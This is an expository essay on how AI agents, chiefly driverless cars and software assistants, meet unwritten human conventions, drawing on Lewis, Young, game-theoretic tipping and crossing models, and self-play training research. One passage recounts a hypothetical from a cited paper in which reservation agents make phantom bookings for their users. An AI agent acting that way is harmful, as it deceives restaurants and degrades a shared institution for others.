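# AI Agents in Institutions Built on Unwritten Human Conventions

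## What unwritten conventions are and how machines meet them

People who share a road, a queue or an online marketplace follow both written rules and habits they pick up from one another. AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by acting in the world over several steps, now work in such places too. Some are driverless cars, and others are software assistants that book, buy and write on a person's behalf. An agent's makers can look up the written rules, but the habits are harder to find out and sometimes conflict with the rules.

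Headlight flashing in Britain is a small example of an unwritten convention. Under Rule 110 in the Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, drivers may flash their headlights only to let other road users know that they are there. Under Rule 111, anyone who sees a flash should never assume that it is an invitation to go. In practice, British drivers flash to mean "after you" or, from close behind, "move over". *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021), a study of British road rules prompted by driverless cars, calls Rule 110 a provision "honoured more in the breach". A petition to the UK Parliament during the 2010–2015 parliament, *flashing headlights should mean 'you have my permission to go'*, sought to change the official meaning to match the habit. The petitioner admitted to having no statistics but reasoned that a signal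 with two opposite meanings probably causes crashes. Safe Driving for Life's *Driving examiners give advice about flashing headlights* describes a near miss of that sort. A driver flashes near a narrow side road, a car emerges from it, and a third driver, Emily, has to brake hard. The examiners ask whether the flash was for the emerging driver or for Emily, and there is no way to tell.

If a driverless car in that street keeps strictly to Rules 110 and 111, it will never move off just because someone flashed their headlights, and a courteous driver may sit waiting for a car that is also waiting. If it has learned what a flash usually means, it will sometimes act on one meant for somebody else.

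### Conventions, norms and rules

A convention is a regular way of acting that people follow because they expect others to follow it, even though another way could have worked. Driving on the right is the standard example. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's full definition, which is demanding. Everyone in the group conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to. They all have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions. Each wants everyone to conform if nearly everyone does, and would have wanted the same for some rival regularity if nearly everyone had followed that instead. All this must also be common knowledge, which means that each person knows it, knows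 that the others know it, and so on.

Headlight flashing fails that test, since plenty of drivers don't do it and some take it to mean the opposite. Critics have argued for decades that the test is too strict. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gives the counterexample of a social circle that has a convention of sending thank-you notes, even though few members still send them. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions, and some later philosophers treat conventionality as a matter of degree. This looser reading fits roads and websites better. But if a convention holds for most people most of the time, an agent that has learned it perfectly will still sometimes be wrong about the person it is dealing with.

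A social norm is a shared expectation about conduct that people back with approval or disapproval. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a café queue, where anyone who cuts in can expect glares and perhaps a rebuke. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they believe others follow it and think one ought to, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011). Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks a convention acts against other people's preferences as well as their own, and the others notice. Gilbert accepted this tendency but denied that it makes disapproval part of what a convention is. The distinction between conventions and norms matters in practice because a glare does nothing to a driverless car, so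 social pressure has to reach the machine through its maker or owner.

A formal rule is a rule that a recognised authority writes down and enforces, such as a traffic law or a website's terms of service. An institution is a lasting arrangement of formal rules, norms and conventions that organises how people deal with one another. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions*, counts language, money, table manners and firms as institutions. Road traffic and a gym's waiting list are also institutions in this broad sense.

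### The four layers of road rules

Tennant and colleagues sort the rules of the road into four layers. Physics determines what drivers can do, law sets what they must and must not do, official advice covers what they should do, and habit is what they tend to do.

The Highway Code's wording distinguishes law from advice. Disobeying a "MUST" is a criminal offence, while ignoring a "should" is not, though it is likely to count as evidence if a dispute reaches court. Rule 110 contains no "MUST" and cites no statute, so a driver who flashes their headlights to let another driver through is going against advice but not breaking the law. Rule 112 does cite a regulation, which bans drivers from sounding the horn while stationary, or in a built-up area at night, unless another road user poses a danger.

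Practices move between the layers. Merging in turn, where cars from two lanes alternate at a bottleneck, is a courtesy that the Highway Code now recommends in very slow traffic and advises against at high speed. Conventions about which side to pass on became rules, and engineers later designed junctions around them. Rules can also give way to conventions. The authorities tolerate some speeding, so drivers follow a limit slightly above the one on the sign.

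Where the layers conflict, road users fall back on common sense, and the police or a court deal with what it doesn't settle. This suits people better than machines. An engineer at a self-driving car company complained to Tennant and colleagues that the law is incomplete and that questions such as who is liable for a crash are often answered only afterwards. The engineer wanted to be told "in advance."

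*The Ripple Effect of Drivers' Behaviour on the Road* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 8,971 drivers in 15 countries, in which 88% agreed that "there are unwritten rules" and a majority thought gestures of thanks or acknowledgement important. Researchers from the London School of Economics and City University carried out the study in cooperation with the tyre maker Goodyear. LSE's *The ripple effect of driving behaviour* (2016) adds that drivers apply right-of-way law flexibly and expect others to do the same.

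The 88% figure is solid evidence that drivers believe in unwritten rules, but much weaker evidence that they believe in the same ones. The question supplied the phrase "unwritten rules", and respondents could agree that such rules exist without agreeing on what they are. The sample was also narrower than "15 countries" may suggest, since Goodyear's *What a difference a little kindness on the road can make* (2015) describes the respondents as drivers in European countries. It left out people who only walk or cycle, although they have to live with drivers' conventions too.

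### Why the rulebook stays unfinished

The obvious remedy, writing the missing rules down, is hard to carry out, and a familiar form of industrial protest suggests why. Staff who "work to rule" do exactly what their contracts require, and the work suffers because it depends on things that no contract mentions. Tennant and colleagues quote the political scientist James Scott, who says the protest reveals "a host of informal practises and improvisations that could never be codified".

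The protest doesn't justify the word "never." A slowdown shows that the present contract leaves out something essential, but a longer contract might have included it. The stronger claim needs an argument like that of the literary theorist Stanley Fish, whom the same study cites. Fish holds that no set of explicit rules can cover every situation that may arise within a practice, and that interpreting a rule in a new situation takes tacit knowledge. Even if one added a second rule about how to interpret the first, someone would still have to interpret the second.

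The Highway Code shows that written rules can anticipate some situations but not all of them. Rule 129 forbids crossing a solid white line on the driver's side, with some exceptions. One lets a driver cross, if the road is clear, to overtake a cyclist, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. The exception doesn't cover a cyclist doing 11 mph, and in that case human drivers will use their judgement. A machine learning researcher gave Tennant and colleagues a similar example from California, where the driver's handbook doesn't mention people who cross the street on a skateboard.

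Some developers think they can close most of the gap. In 2019 a group of researchers and a self-driving company called for a "Digital Highway Code", a complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and driving conventions. It would specify, for instance, when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction, mount the pavement or pass a defective traffic light. The driving-technology company Mobileye has published a model called Responsibility Sensitive Safety, which defines mathematically what counts as a dangerous situation, what caused it and what the proper response is. One promoter of the model has suggested that such principles could become a binding contract for the road. Tennant and colleagues object that this would turn habits that vary from place to place into one standard, with little room for local adjustment. Fish's argument gives reason to doubt that such rules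 could ever be complete, but a rulebook that covered most dangerous situations could still prevent many crashes, even if the car fell back on its default behaviour when it met the skateboarder.

Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, such as laws, from implicit ones, which nobody can put precisely into words. People learn implicit norms by watching what others do and what others punish. A system that learns from examples could in principle do the same, so it may not need written rules. Normative competence is the ability to find out which norms apply in a setting and act on them. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) includes normative competence among its goals for AI agents, and warns that without it, trading bots could follow the letter of market regulations but violate their spirit for profit.

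### Conventions that fill gaps and conventions that break the law

Learning from what people do has an obvious hazard, which is that people speed.

Some conventions fill gaps in the law, as when a driver with the right of way lets another car join the traffic, or two lanes merge in turn. These habits are legal, and a machine that learns them only becomes easier to share a road with. Other conventions, most commonly speeding, break the law. American drivers have names for local ones, such as the "California roll", slowing at a stop sign without stopping, and the "Pittsburgh left", turning left across oncoming traffic just as the light goes green. Tennant and colleagues observe that the flexibility that helps drivers cope with the unexpected also contributes to this routine lawbreaking.

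There is a serious case for machines copying conventions that break the law, too. Human drivers base their expectations on other human drivers, so a car that waits where everyone else would roll forward surprises whoever is behind it. Some engineers have concluded that automated cars should treat traffic rules as less than absolute, as people do. In *Automated Cars meet Human Drivers*, the philosophers Nyholm and Smids reply that some human habits are a bad standard to copy. They argue that speeding raises risk beyond what a society has democratically agreed to accept, and they would rather get human drivers to follow the rules.

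Tennant and colleagues' answer is persuasive on speeding, but the line between habits that fill gaps in the law and habits that break it is less clear elsewhere. A driver who makes way for an ambulance may have to break a rule, and hardly anyone would want a machine to refuse. The headlight flash goes against official advice but breaks no law. In a 1985 study of Egyptian traffic, which Tennant and colleagues themselves call dated, drivers went through red lights late at night and drove on pavements under a workable set of shared informal rules. Telling a machine to copy the habits that fill gaps and refuse the ones that break the law is a sensible start, but in a place like that the machine would drive differently from nearly everyone else.

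### Adaptation, redesign and the mixtures between them

In adaptation, the agent learns and follows the conventions it finds. In redesign, people change the rules, the spaces, the interfaces or their own habits so that agents can work there. The Digital Highway Code would be a redesign of the rules. Some self-driving enthusiasts have gone further and proposed that pedestrians carry radio tags so that sensors can detect them. Tennant and colleagues ask what happens when the system fails to detect someone without a tag. They worry that such people could be shut out of parts of the road network, much as pedestrians lost road space to cars when Americans began to call them jaywalkers.

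Many proposals mix the two. Labels show people that an agent is a machine, so it can go on behaving a little oddly while they adjust what they expect of it. This takes effort. Nyholm and Smids point out that a driver would have to keep up two sets of expectations at once, one for people and one for machines. Separate spaces, such as dedicated lanes, reduce the encounters in which conventions matter, but somebody has to give up the space. Written rules for machines only would leave human habits unchanged and specify what the agent should do where human practice and the law disagree.

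Nyholm and Smids set out three options for mixed traffic, in which automated vehicles share the road with human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians:

- Automated vehicles could behave more like human drivers. This is adaptation, and it was the option that dominated debate when they wrote.
- Human drivers could behave more like machines. This is redesign aimed at people. Speed limiters in ordinary cars would do it, and so would locks that stop a drunk driver from starting the engine.
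- People could stay involved in operating the automated vehicles, and supply the judgement that the machine lacks. The objection is that designers may hand people tasks that the average driver cannot perform, such as taking over in the last moments before a crash.

Such distinctions are useful for asking who has to change in any given scheme and who bears the burden of that change. Tennant and colleagues say they "look hopeless" next to the complexity of real roads, and perhaps they are hopeless as a list of policies to choose between, since one city could easily pursue all three at once. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) reports that every strategy proposed so far has drawbacks for values such as safety, democracy or accountability.

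Most of the evidence on these questions comes from driverless cars, which have been encountering strangers' conventions on public roads for years. Researchers can watch these encounters, and crashes leave records. Unlike cars, software agents can act faster than people can respond, and thousands of copies of one design can all make the same mistake. They also have no visible body to help bystanders recognise a machine or, as Leibo and colleagues stress, work out whom to hold to account.

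## Game models of coordination between people and machines

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models of convention are much simpler than any real street or website, but researchers can use them to work out when people will keep or drop a convention, and what changes once some of the parties are machines.

The basic concept is the equilibrium, a pattern of choices in which nobody gains by being the only one to change. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. H. Peyton Young's *The Economics of Convention* (1996) defines a convention as an equilibrium that everyone expects in a situation that has more than one. Young remarks that without conventions, two drivers who met would have to get out and negotiate which side to take.

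### Precedents and obvious answers

Lewis's *Convention* (1969) starts from what he called coordination problems, in which people want mostly the same thing and have at least two ways to get it, but succeed only if their choices fit together. In Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Both parties wanted to reconnect, which required one to ring and the other to wait. Residents settled on the convention that the original caller rang back, though the opposite rule would have worked almost as well. The convention lasted for a decade or so, until the cut-offs stopped.

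People usually solve such problems by doing what worked last time, but any precedent fits more than one rule. Suppose Ann calls Bob, the line drops and Ann calls back. The next day Bob calls Ann and the line drops again. Doing the same as yesterday could mean that Ann calls back, or that the original caller, now Bob, does. Lewis thought that precedents guide people only because people mostly notice the same analogies and ignore the countless others. A machine that learns from examples may pick up a different analogy from the one people notice, and then clash with them in a new situation even though its behavior fits every example they gave it.

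People also need confidence in one another, and how much they need depends on how much they would lose if they were wrong. In one of Lewis's examples, an action has a payoff of 3 if the other person does their part and −26 if they don't, while the alternative has a payoff of 0 or 1. The first action is worth taking only for someone who is more than 90% sure that the other person will do their part.

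Lewis argued that fines for driving on the wrong side of the road don't make the choice of side any less conventional, because if he expected everyone else to drive on the left he would too, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". That is right when the alternative is a head-on collision. It is less convincing for conventions such as merging in turn, where a clash may delay drivers by only a few seconds and a modest fine could easily matter more to them than the delay.

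Where no precedent exists, people look for whatever stands out. Lewis took this idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In a passage that *Focal points and the power of implicit shared salience* (2025) reprints, Schelling imagines a couple who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. Neither can simply predict where the other will go, since the other is trying to make the same prediction. They need a place so obvious that "each will be sure that the other is sure" of it. Schelling called such a place a focal point. Lewis notes that it could even be a uniquely bad choice, provided that everyone notices it and expects the others to notice it.

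Schelling informally surveyed students about where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York, and many chose the clock in Grand Central Station at noon, according to the American Economic Association. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* reports that later experiments have widely replicated the effect in games where every answer is equally good. Schelling believed that the effect also occurs when people can talk, and told Region Focus (2005) that open negotiations also need something to bring the parties to a common expectation.

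A focal point works only among people who find the same things obvious. A visitor trying to meet someone in New York wouldn't choose Grand Central without having heard of it. Software trained on human writing may share much of the human sense of what stands out, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a self-driving car that ranks gaps in traffic by seconds to collision.

### How conventions arise and collapse

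In Lewis's account of convention, people reason about one another's reasoning. *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) points out that mainstream game theorists took up convention later and by a different route, and so overlooked much of what was distinctive in Lewis's version. In Young's model, first published in 1993, people by contrast need to know very little about each other.

*The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes a model of how a population moves from one convention to another. In each round, two people chosen at random play a coordination game. Each has seen a small random sample of what others did in recent rounds and makes the choice that would do best against that sample. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or tries something different. These deviations usually have no lasting effect. Very rarely, enough of them occur close together that people who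 sample them change their choice, others sample those people in turn, and the whole population moves to another convention.

If mistakes are very rare, in the long run the population will typically spend almost all its time at one convention, which Young calls stochastically stable. In a game with two choices, this is usually the convention in which everyone makes the risk-dominant choice, the one that is best for someone who thinks the other person is equally likely to choose either. It may not be the convention that leaves everyone best off.

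The model predicts long periods without change, followed by sudden shifts. Young's example of persistence is retirement at 65 in the United States. In the early 1960s a change in the law made the expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, but retirements still bunched at 65 until well into the 1990s. His example of sudden change is foot-binding in China, which lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. These cases fit the theory but don't test it very hard, since other theories also allow for habits that change slowly and collapse quickly. Young also acknowledges that the theory does not directly predict how long a population will take to settle.

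Two of Young's assumptions fit machines poorly. He assumes that one person is too small a part of the population to influence it, except for village elders and others in small groups. The standard version of his model also assumes that people make mistakes independently. If 1,000 drivers each err 1% of the time, independently, the chance that 400 will make the same mistake at once is practically nil. But if 400 cars run the same software, a single update can cause them all to do so.

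### Habit on a ring road

The people in Young's model respond to what they have recently seen. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention* (2003), the economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen tested whether habit adds anything. They simulated 40 drivers, half going each way, on a two-lane ring divided into 100 zones. At every move, a driver looks ten zones ahead, considers which side other cars are using and whether a collision is about to happen, and chooses left or right. Habit also pulls the driver towards the side it has used most. Two drivers who collide die, and new drivers with no habits replace them.

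Drivers often, but not always, converged on the same side of the road. Across runs with different model settings, the strength of habit accounted for 62% of the variation in how far drivers converged, more than any other factor. Habit helped only in combination with collisions, which removed drivers whose other dispositions suited the road badly. Simple inertia, in which a driver repeats its last three positions, had a weaker effect.

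Even a low rate of random error could destroy an established convention. A mistake caused a crash, the crash brought in two newcomers who were badly adapted to the road, and they caused further crashes. In one run without error, 18 nimble cars kept to the opposite side from everyone else indefinitely, because they dodged oncoming traffic and no cars died.

In the simulation, habit mattered less when drivers could see further ahead. Machines that share maps and sensor data can see a long way, so they may need habit less, while the people around them still depend on it. A newly deployed fleet resembles the simulation's replacement drivers only if its makers have taught it nothing about local practice. The comparison is limited because hardly any real driver learns the correct side of the road by surviving, and the simulated ring has no law, signals or driving lessons.

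### Tipping shares

A small coordination game shows what it takes to replace a convention. People meet in random pairs, and each follows either an old convention or a new one. Each person gets 2 if both follow the old one, 3 if both follow the new one, and 0 if they mismatch.

Let *x* be the share of the population that follows the new convention. Someone who follows it can expect 3*x*, while someone who stays with the old one can expect 2(1 − *x*). Switching is better when 3*x* is greater than 2(1 − *x*), so more than 40% of the population must follow the new convention before the rest gain by switching. This threshold is called the tipping share. Below it, each person does better with the old convention, although everyone would be better off if they all switched together.

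Suppose a mismatch gives each party a payoff of −10, as it might when the convention is about who passes on which side. The new convention is then worth 3*x* − 10(1 − *x*) and the old one 2(1 − *x*) − 10*x*, and the tipping share rises to 48%. If the payoff from a mismatch is −100, the tipping share is 49.8%, and it stays below 50% however large the loss. As the loss grows, people care more about matching the majority, and the new convention's higher payoff does less to lower the tipping share.

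So far both parties have suffered equally from a clash. If only one of them does, the result changes much more:

| Who loses 10 in a mismatch | Tipping share for the new convention |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% |
| Both parties | 48% |
| Only the one following the new convention | 80% |
| Only the one following the old convention | about 13% |

If only the people who switch first are hurt when conventions clash, four fifths of the population must switch before the next person gains by joining them. The old convention is then risk-dominant, so in Young's model the population would spend nearly all of the long run following it, even though everyone would be better off under the new one. Such one-sided clashes are common on roads, where a pedestrian who tries a new convention with drivers takes nearly all of the physical risk.

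An authority can lower the tipping share by fining those who follow the old convention. In the game where both parties lose 10, a fine of 1 lowers it from 48% to 44%. A government can also avoid the problem by setting a day for everyone to switch, as Sweden did in 1967 when it moved traffic from the left side of the road to the right.

### Machines that never switch

Suppose this population also includes machines that always follow the old convention, and nobody can tell them from people. If machines make up 20% of the population and neither party loses anything in a mismatch, 50% of the people must switch before the rest gain by following, compared with 40% without machines. If machines make up more than 60%, even the last person to switch doesn't gain by it. When both parties lose 10 in a mismatch, this limit falls to 52%.

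A block of machines that always follows the new convention instead makes it easier for people to switch. When machines make up 20% of the population, only a quarter of the people need to switch before the rest gain by switching. Once machines pass 40%, even the first person to switch gains. This case appeals to designers because a fleet of machines could lead people to a better convention without anyone giving an order.

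By the same arithmetic, a fleet can also lead people to a worse convention. Suppose everyone already follows the convention worth 3, and machines arrive that know only the one worth 2. Once the machines exceed 60% of the population, or 52% if a mismatch costs 10, each person gains by switching to the machines' convention.

Labelling the machines reduces the block's influence, because people can then follow one convention with machines and another among themselves. That could work for headlight signals or haggling online, but not for choosing which side of the road to drive on.

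Random pairing is the least realistic assumption here, since most people deal mainly with neighbours, colleagues and regular customers. Young describes an experiment by Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli in which players earned a reward if they and their partner gave the same name to a face. When players met only their neighbours on a ring, several local names had taken hold by round 10, with disagreement where the groups using them met. When anyone could meet anyone, a single name had displaced the rest by round 24. A fleet operating in a few districts could therefore pass the tipping share there while it is still a trivial part of a country's traffic. Researchers have also looked for tipping in groups consisting only of language models.

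Most software agents, unlike the machines in this game, get frequent updates. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers usually train a system as if its environment were fixed, although people, organisations and other software all respond to the system once it is in use. They imagine competing reservation agents that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are officially full, even though each agent has done what its makers asked.

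Trivedi and colleagues conclude that introducing a powerful agent can tip a community from one equilibrium into a worse one, which may then be hard to leave. Their restaurant story is invented, and they argue a position without measuring how often such shifts happen. Their point about speed is harder to dismiss, because AI developers can make changes in days that might take an organisation months. The people in a tipping model may therefore still be learning one convention when the machines have moved to the next.

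### The crossing game

Crossing in front of a car is a form of chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In its two pure-strategy equilibria, either the pedestrian crosses and the car yields, or the car goes and the pedestrian waits. Each side prefers the equilibrium in which it goes first, whereas coordination games assume that people mostly want the same outcome.

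Suppose a pedestrian who crosses gains 1 if the car yields and loses 100 if it doesn't, while waiting gives 0. If the car yields with probability *p*, the expected payoff from crossing is *p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 100/101, or about 99%. Waiting is therefore better even when the car yields 90% of the time.

Now suppose human drivers yield half the time and automated vehicles (AVs) always yield. If the pedestrian can't tell them apart and AVs make up a share *a* of the traffic, the chance that the next car will yield is *a* + 0.5(1 − *a*). This exceeds 99% only when *a* is above 98%. Even if AVs made up 95% of traffic, a careful pedestrian would still have to treat every car as if a person might be driving. If a label or roof sensors identify the AVs, the pedestrian can safely step out in front of even the first one in town.

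The 98% figure depends heavily on the model's inputs. If human drivers yield 90% of the time, AVs need to be only about 90% of traffic. A loss of 100 is also far too low for being run over if a gain of 1 stands for a few seconds saved, and a more realistic figure would push the required confidence much closer to certainty. Yet people cross in front of human drivers every day. They judge distance and speed and look for signs that the driver is slowing, so they rarely have to rely on the average yielding rate alone. The model is most useful for showing why labels matter so much, and is poor at predicting how many people will cross.

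### Will pedestrians take over the street?

Pedestrians often have the legal right of way at a crossing but hesitate to use it because the driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018), the transport scholar Adam Millard-Ball argues that pedestrians will be able to cross with impunity in front of autonomous vehicles (AVs) that reliably stop. City streets may then come to favour people on foot, and AVs may become so slow in busy areas that some travellers prefer to drive themselves. He also considers the possibility that governments will restrain pedestrians through enforcement or barriers.

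The argument is strongest on crowded streets, where each person delays the car by only a few seconds but another is always ready to step out. The word "exploitation" makes this sound more alarming than it is, because many of the people who hold up an AV at a marked crossing would only be using a right of way they already had but were too frightened to claim. People who cross mid-block or against the signal would be taking priority they had no right to before.

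There are several replies, and the crossing game gives some idea of how much each is worth.

The law could penalise crossing in the wrong place, and an AV's cameras could supply the evidence. Since a safe crossing gains the pedestrian only 1, an expected penalty slightly larger than that would deter a pedestrian who weighs only gains and losses. But the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting it, so a city would need either heavy fines or constant surveillance to deter people from saving a few seconds, and pedestrians would bear that burden because AVs yield to them.

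Courtesy may have some of the same effect for free. Most people don't walk out in front of every driver who would stop for them. If the embarrassment of holding somebody up lowers their payoff by more than 1, they will wait even when *p* is 100%. Experiments can test whether people feel such embarrassment towards an empty car, and researchers have measured how readily people exploit machines.

Imperfect trust also deters pedestrians from crossing in front of AVs. A pedestrian who thinks that AVs stop only 98% of the time, because sensors fail or roads are wet, won't step in front of one, however many are on the road. This deterrent weakens as AVs improve. It would be strange to rely on it as a policy, since it works only as long as people think the cars are somewhat dangerous.

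The last reply is that the car should sometimes refuse to yield. On the numbers above, crossing stops being worthwhile if the car refuses slightly more than once in a hundred encounters. But this puts lives at risk, and those who misjudge it would include children, drunk people and visitors who don't know what the car will do. In a gentler version, the car edges forward or brakes late, so that a pedestrian who steps out only has to jump back. If the pedestrian's loss is then 4 instead of 100, crossing is worthwhile whenever the car yields more than 80% of the time. To discourage crossing, the car would have to stand firm in at least a fifth of encounters, and its software would have to distinguish reliably between a bluff and an emergency.

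These models treat each crossing as a separate event between strangers. On a real street, people watch each other, and a few who learn that the cars always stop can teach the rest within days. Negotiating software has a similar weakness. If sellers can recognise a buying agent and know that it always accepts a third offer, they have no reason to make a good first offer. However, firmness is much easier to build into software agents than into cars, because refusing an online offer doesn't physically injure anyone.

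### How unequal shares become customary

In the game of Chicken, one side gets the better deal each time. Models by the philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor explain how it can always be the same side, even though nobody intended to be unfair.

Two people divide a sum of 10 by each naming a share. If the shares add up to 10 or less, both get what they named, and otherwise neither gets anything. In a simple version, each person can demand 4, 5 or 6, and over time people copy demands that have worked well. When everyone belongs to a single group, they usually settle on 5 each. When there are two recognisable groups, people can learn one habit for dealing with their own group and another for dealing with the other. Members of one group may come to demand 6 from the other, whose members learn to ask for 4. This is an equilibrium. A person from the losing group who asks for a fair 5 meets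 someone demanding 6 and gets nothing. The groups in the model differ only in a visible mark that lets people treat them differently, with no prejudice or difference in ability.

Which group ends up with 4 depends partly on how fast each one learns. Suppose that all three demands are equally common on both sides at the start. Asking for 4 always succeeds, so it earns 4. Asking for 5 succeeds two times in three and earns about 3.3 on average, and asking for 6 succeeds one time in three and earns 2 on average. The group that learns faster therefore moves towards 4 first. Asking for 6 then earns the most for the slower group, which learns to do so, and the unequal split becomes established. Biologists use the name "Red King effect" for a similar pattern, in which the species that evolves more slowly gets the better deal.

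Bruner and O'Connor apply this to minorities. Members of a small group constantly meet members of the large group, who seldom meet them. The minority has more practice and more at stake, so it adapts faster, often to its own disadvantage.

Learning fast can also be an advantage. If the possible demands are 2, 5 and 8, the lowest demand earns only 2 at the start, against about 3.3 for the middle demand and 2.7 for the highest, so a fast learner no longer has a reason to give way first. Bruner and O'Connor have also modelled groups with unequal power. In their models, the side with more to fall back on if bargaining fails tends to finish with the larger share.

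A machine that never changes is the slowest possible learner, so the outcome depends on what its maker set it to do. If it demands 6, the people who deal with it learn to accept 4. If it gives way, as the AV at the kerb does, they learn to take the larger share. Who has to adapt also depends on how common AVs are. While AVs are rare, they meet human drivers all day but most drivers hardly ever meet an AV, so the pressure to adapt falls on the AVs' makers. When AVs are the majority, it will fall on the remaining human drivers.

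Information has its own effect on bargaining, and Young describes an experiment by Edoardo Gallo that tested this effect with a computer program as the seller. Groups of six human buyers bargained with the program repeatedly over 17 units and learned about its past demands through a network. In one version, each buyer saw eight earlier demands. In another, one well-connected buyer saw ten and the other five saw only two each. Most groups settled on a customary split, after 33 rounds on average, and buyers in the evenly connected network demanded about 10% more. Young attributes this to sample size, since someone who sees only two past demands can be discouraged if both are greedy, while someone who sees more treats the greedy ones as exceptions. A seller's agent with records of every past sale would have a much bigger advantage over an ordinary customer than the program had in this experiment.

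Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, is more hopeful about the very long run. He treats an institution's rules as terms that different classes of people must agree on before they can deal with each other at all. In his example of property in marriage, sole ownership gives the owner 5 and the other partner 1, joint ownership gives each partner 3, and failure to agree gives both nothing. Under sole ownership, the partner with 1 gains by holding out for joint ownership once more than a quarter of prospective partners seem willing to accept it. Under joint ownership, a partner gains by holding out for the 5 only if more than three eighths of prospective partners seem willing to accept 1. Unequal rules are therefore easier to dislodge, and in the model, arrangements in which every class does fairly well tend to prevail over a long enough period.

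That is some comfort, but the long run here may be longer than anyone's working life, and Young warns against taking the marriage result too literally. The model also applies only when people can walk away from a deal and lose nothing worse than the deal, which isn't true of a pedestrian in traffic.

These bargaining models include no authority that can set or limit the split. Their groups learn by trial and error how to divide a fixed sum, with no minimum wage, consumer law or court to rule out the worst splits. On an online marketplace, however, the company that runs the site can write a 6–4 split into its terms of service from the first day. The models also assume that each player keeps its share, whereas a machine's winnings go to its owner or user, who may live far from the people on the other side of the bargain.

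## Simulations and benchmarks of agents that follow human conventions

In the bargaining models, a machine follows whatever convention its maker chose. Often, though, the maker chooses none, and the agent picks one up in training. Many agents are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error for a reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, point out that this typically takes orders of magnitude more practice than a person needs. People can't practice with an agent for that long, so it trains in a simulation, usually with copies of itself, a method called self-play.

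### Why self-play can settle on the wrong convention

Self-play works very well for Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In such two-player games, an equilibrium strategy learned through self-play guarantees the same minimum result against any opponent, including a human champion.

In coordination games, an agent that plays one equilibrium perfectly isn't guaranteed to succeed, because everyone around it may be playing another. Self-play rewards copies of an agent for agreeing with each other, whatever they agree on.

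Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents in a simulated traffic game, in which ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals and each sees only its own surroundings. Repeated training runs produced two conventions, which differed in the side of the road the agents kept to. Agents scored well with partners trained on the same convention and worse with partners trained on the other. Developers would not see this problem in an agent's training scores, because it appears only when the agent meets agents that follow the other convention.

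### Three early remedies

Lerer and Peysakhovich's remedy was to add a small sample of the real group's behaviour to self-play. Training then raises the sum of two quantities:

reward from play + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take action *a* in situation *s*, and the sum runs over the situations and actions in the sample. The weight λ sets how much the sample counts. A few observations of real driving are enough to show which side of the road people use but far too few to teach driving, so the agent learns the convention from the sample and the skill from self-play. In the traffic game, agents trained this way scored nearly as well as agents that had trained alongside the group, while agents that only imitated the sample did not. The method also worked in a game where players gain most by taking a risk together, although agents trained by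 self-play alone very rarely learn to take that risk.

Forced copying can backfire, however. Suppose five agents each gain by matching the others, and training makes one always choose A because the sample contains A. The other four may settle on B, a split that the real group never had. To guard against this, Lerer and Peysakhovich gradually reduce the weight on the sample during training.

The method also assumes that the group already has a stable convention. That is reasonable for which side of the road to drive on, but not for headlight flashing, because a sample of British drivers would contain both meanings.

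In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll and colleagues (2019) recorded pairs of people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, trained a program to imitate them, and then trained an agent to be a good partner for the imitator. This agent played better with real people than agents trained by self-play did. However, it can only be as good as the imitator, and training the imitator requires recording the right people first.

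Hu and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used no human data. In their simplest example, two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. They get a reward only if they pull the same one, which is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Copies of an agent trained together settle on one of the nine, but two agents trained separately match only about one time in nine. Other-play shuffles the labels of interchangeable options during training so that an agent cannot rely on an arbitrary choice, and the agent learns to pull the 0.9 lever. That lever is a focal point of the kind Lewis described, which stands out because it is uniquely bad. The method does not help when two options are exactly alike and people have settled on one arbitrarily, as with keeping left or right.

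Later work has mostly tried to get better results from less data. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) builds directly on Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, and attributes its benefit to a wider range of starting points from which self-play reaches the group's convention. It also distinguishes agents that learn an existing convention from agents whose designers built in behaviour that people like. The second kind can appear to behave equally well until it joins a group with different conventions.

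### A café with a hidden norm

These methods mostly prepare an agent before it enters an institution. But a new worker at a care home has to learn on the spot where not to walk and when it is all right to change the television channel. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a benchmark of normative competence.

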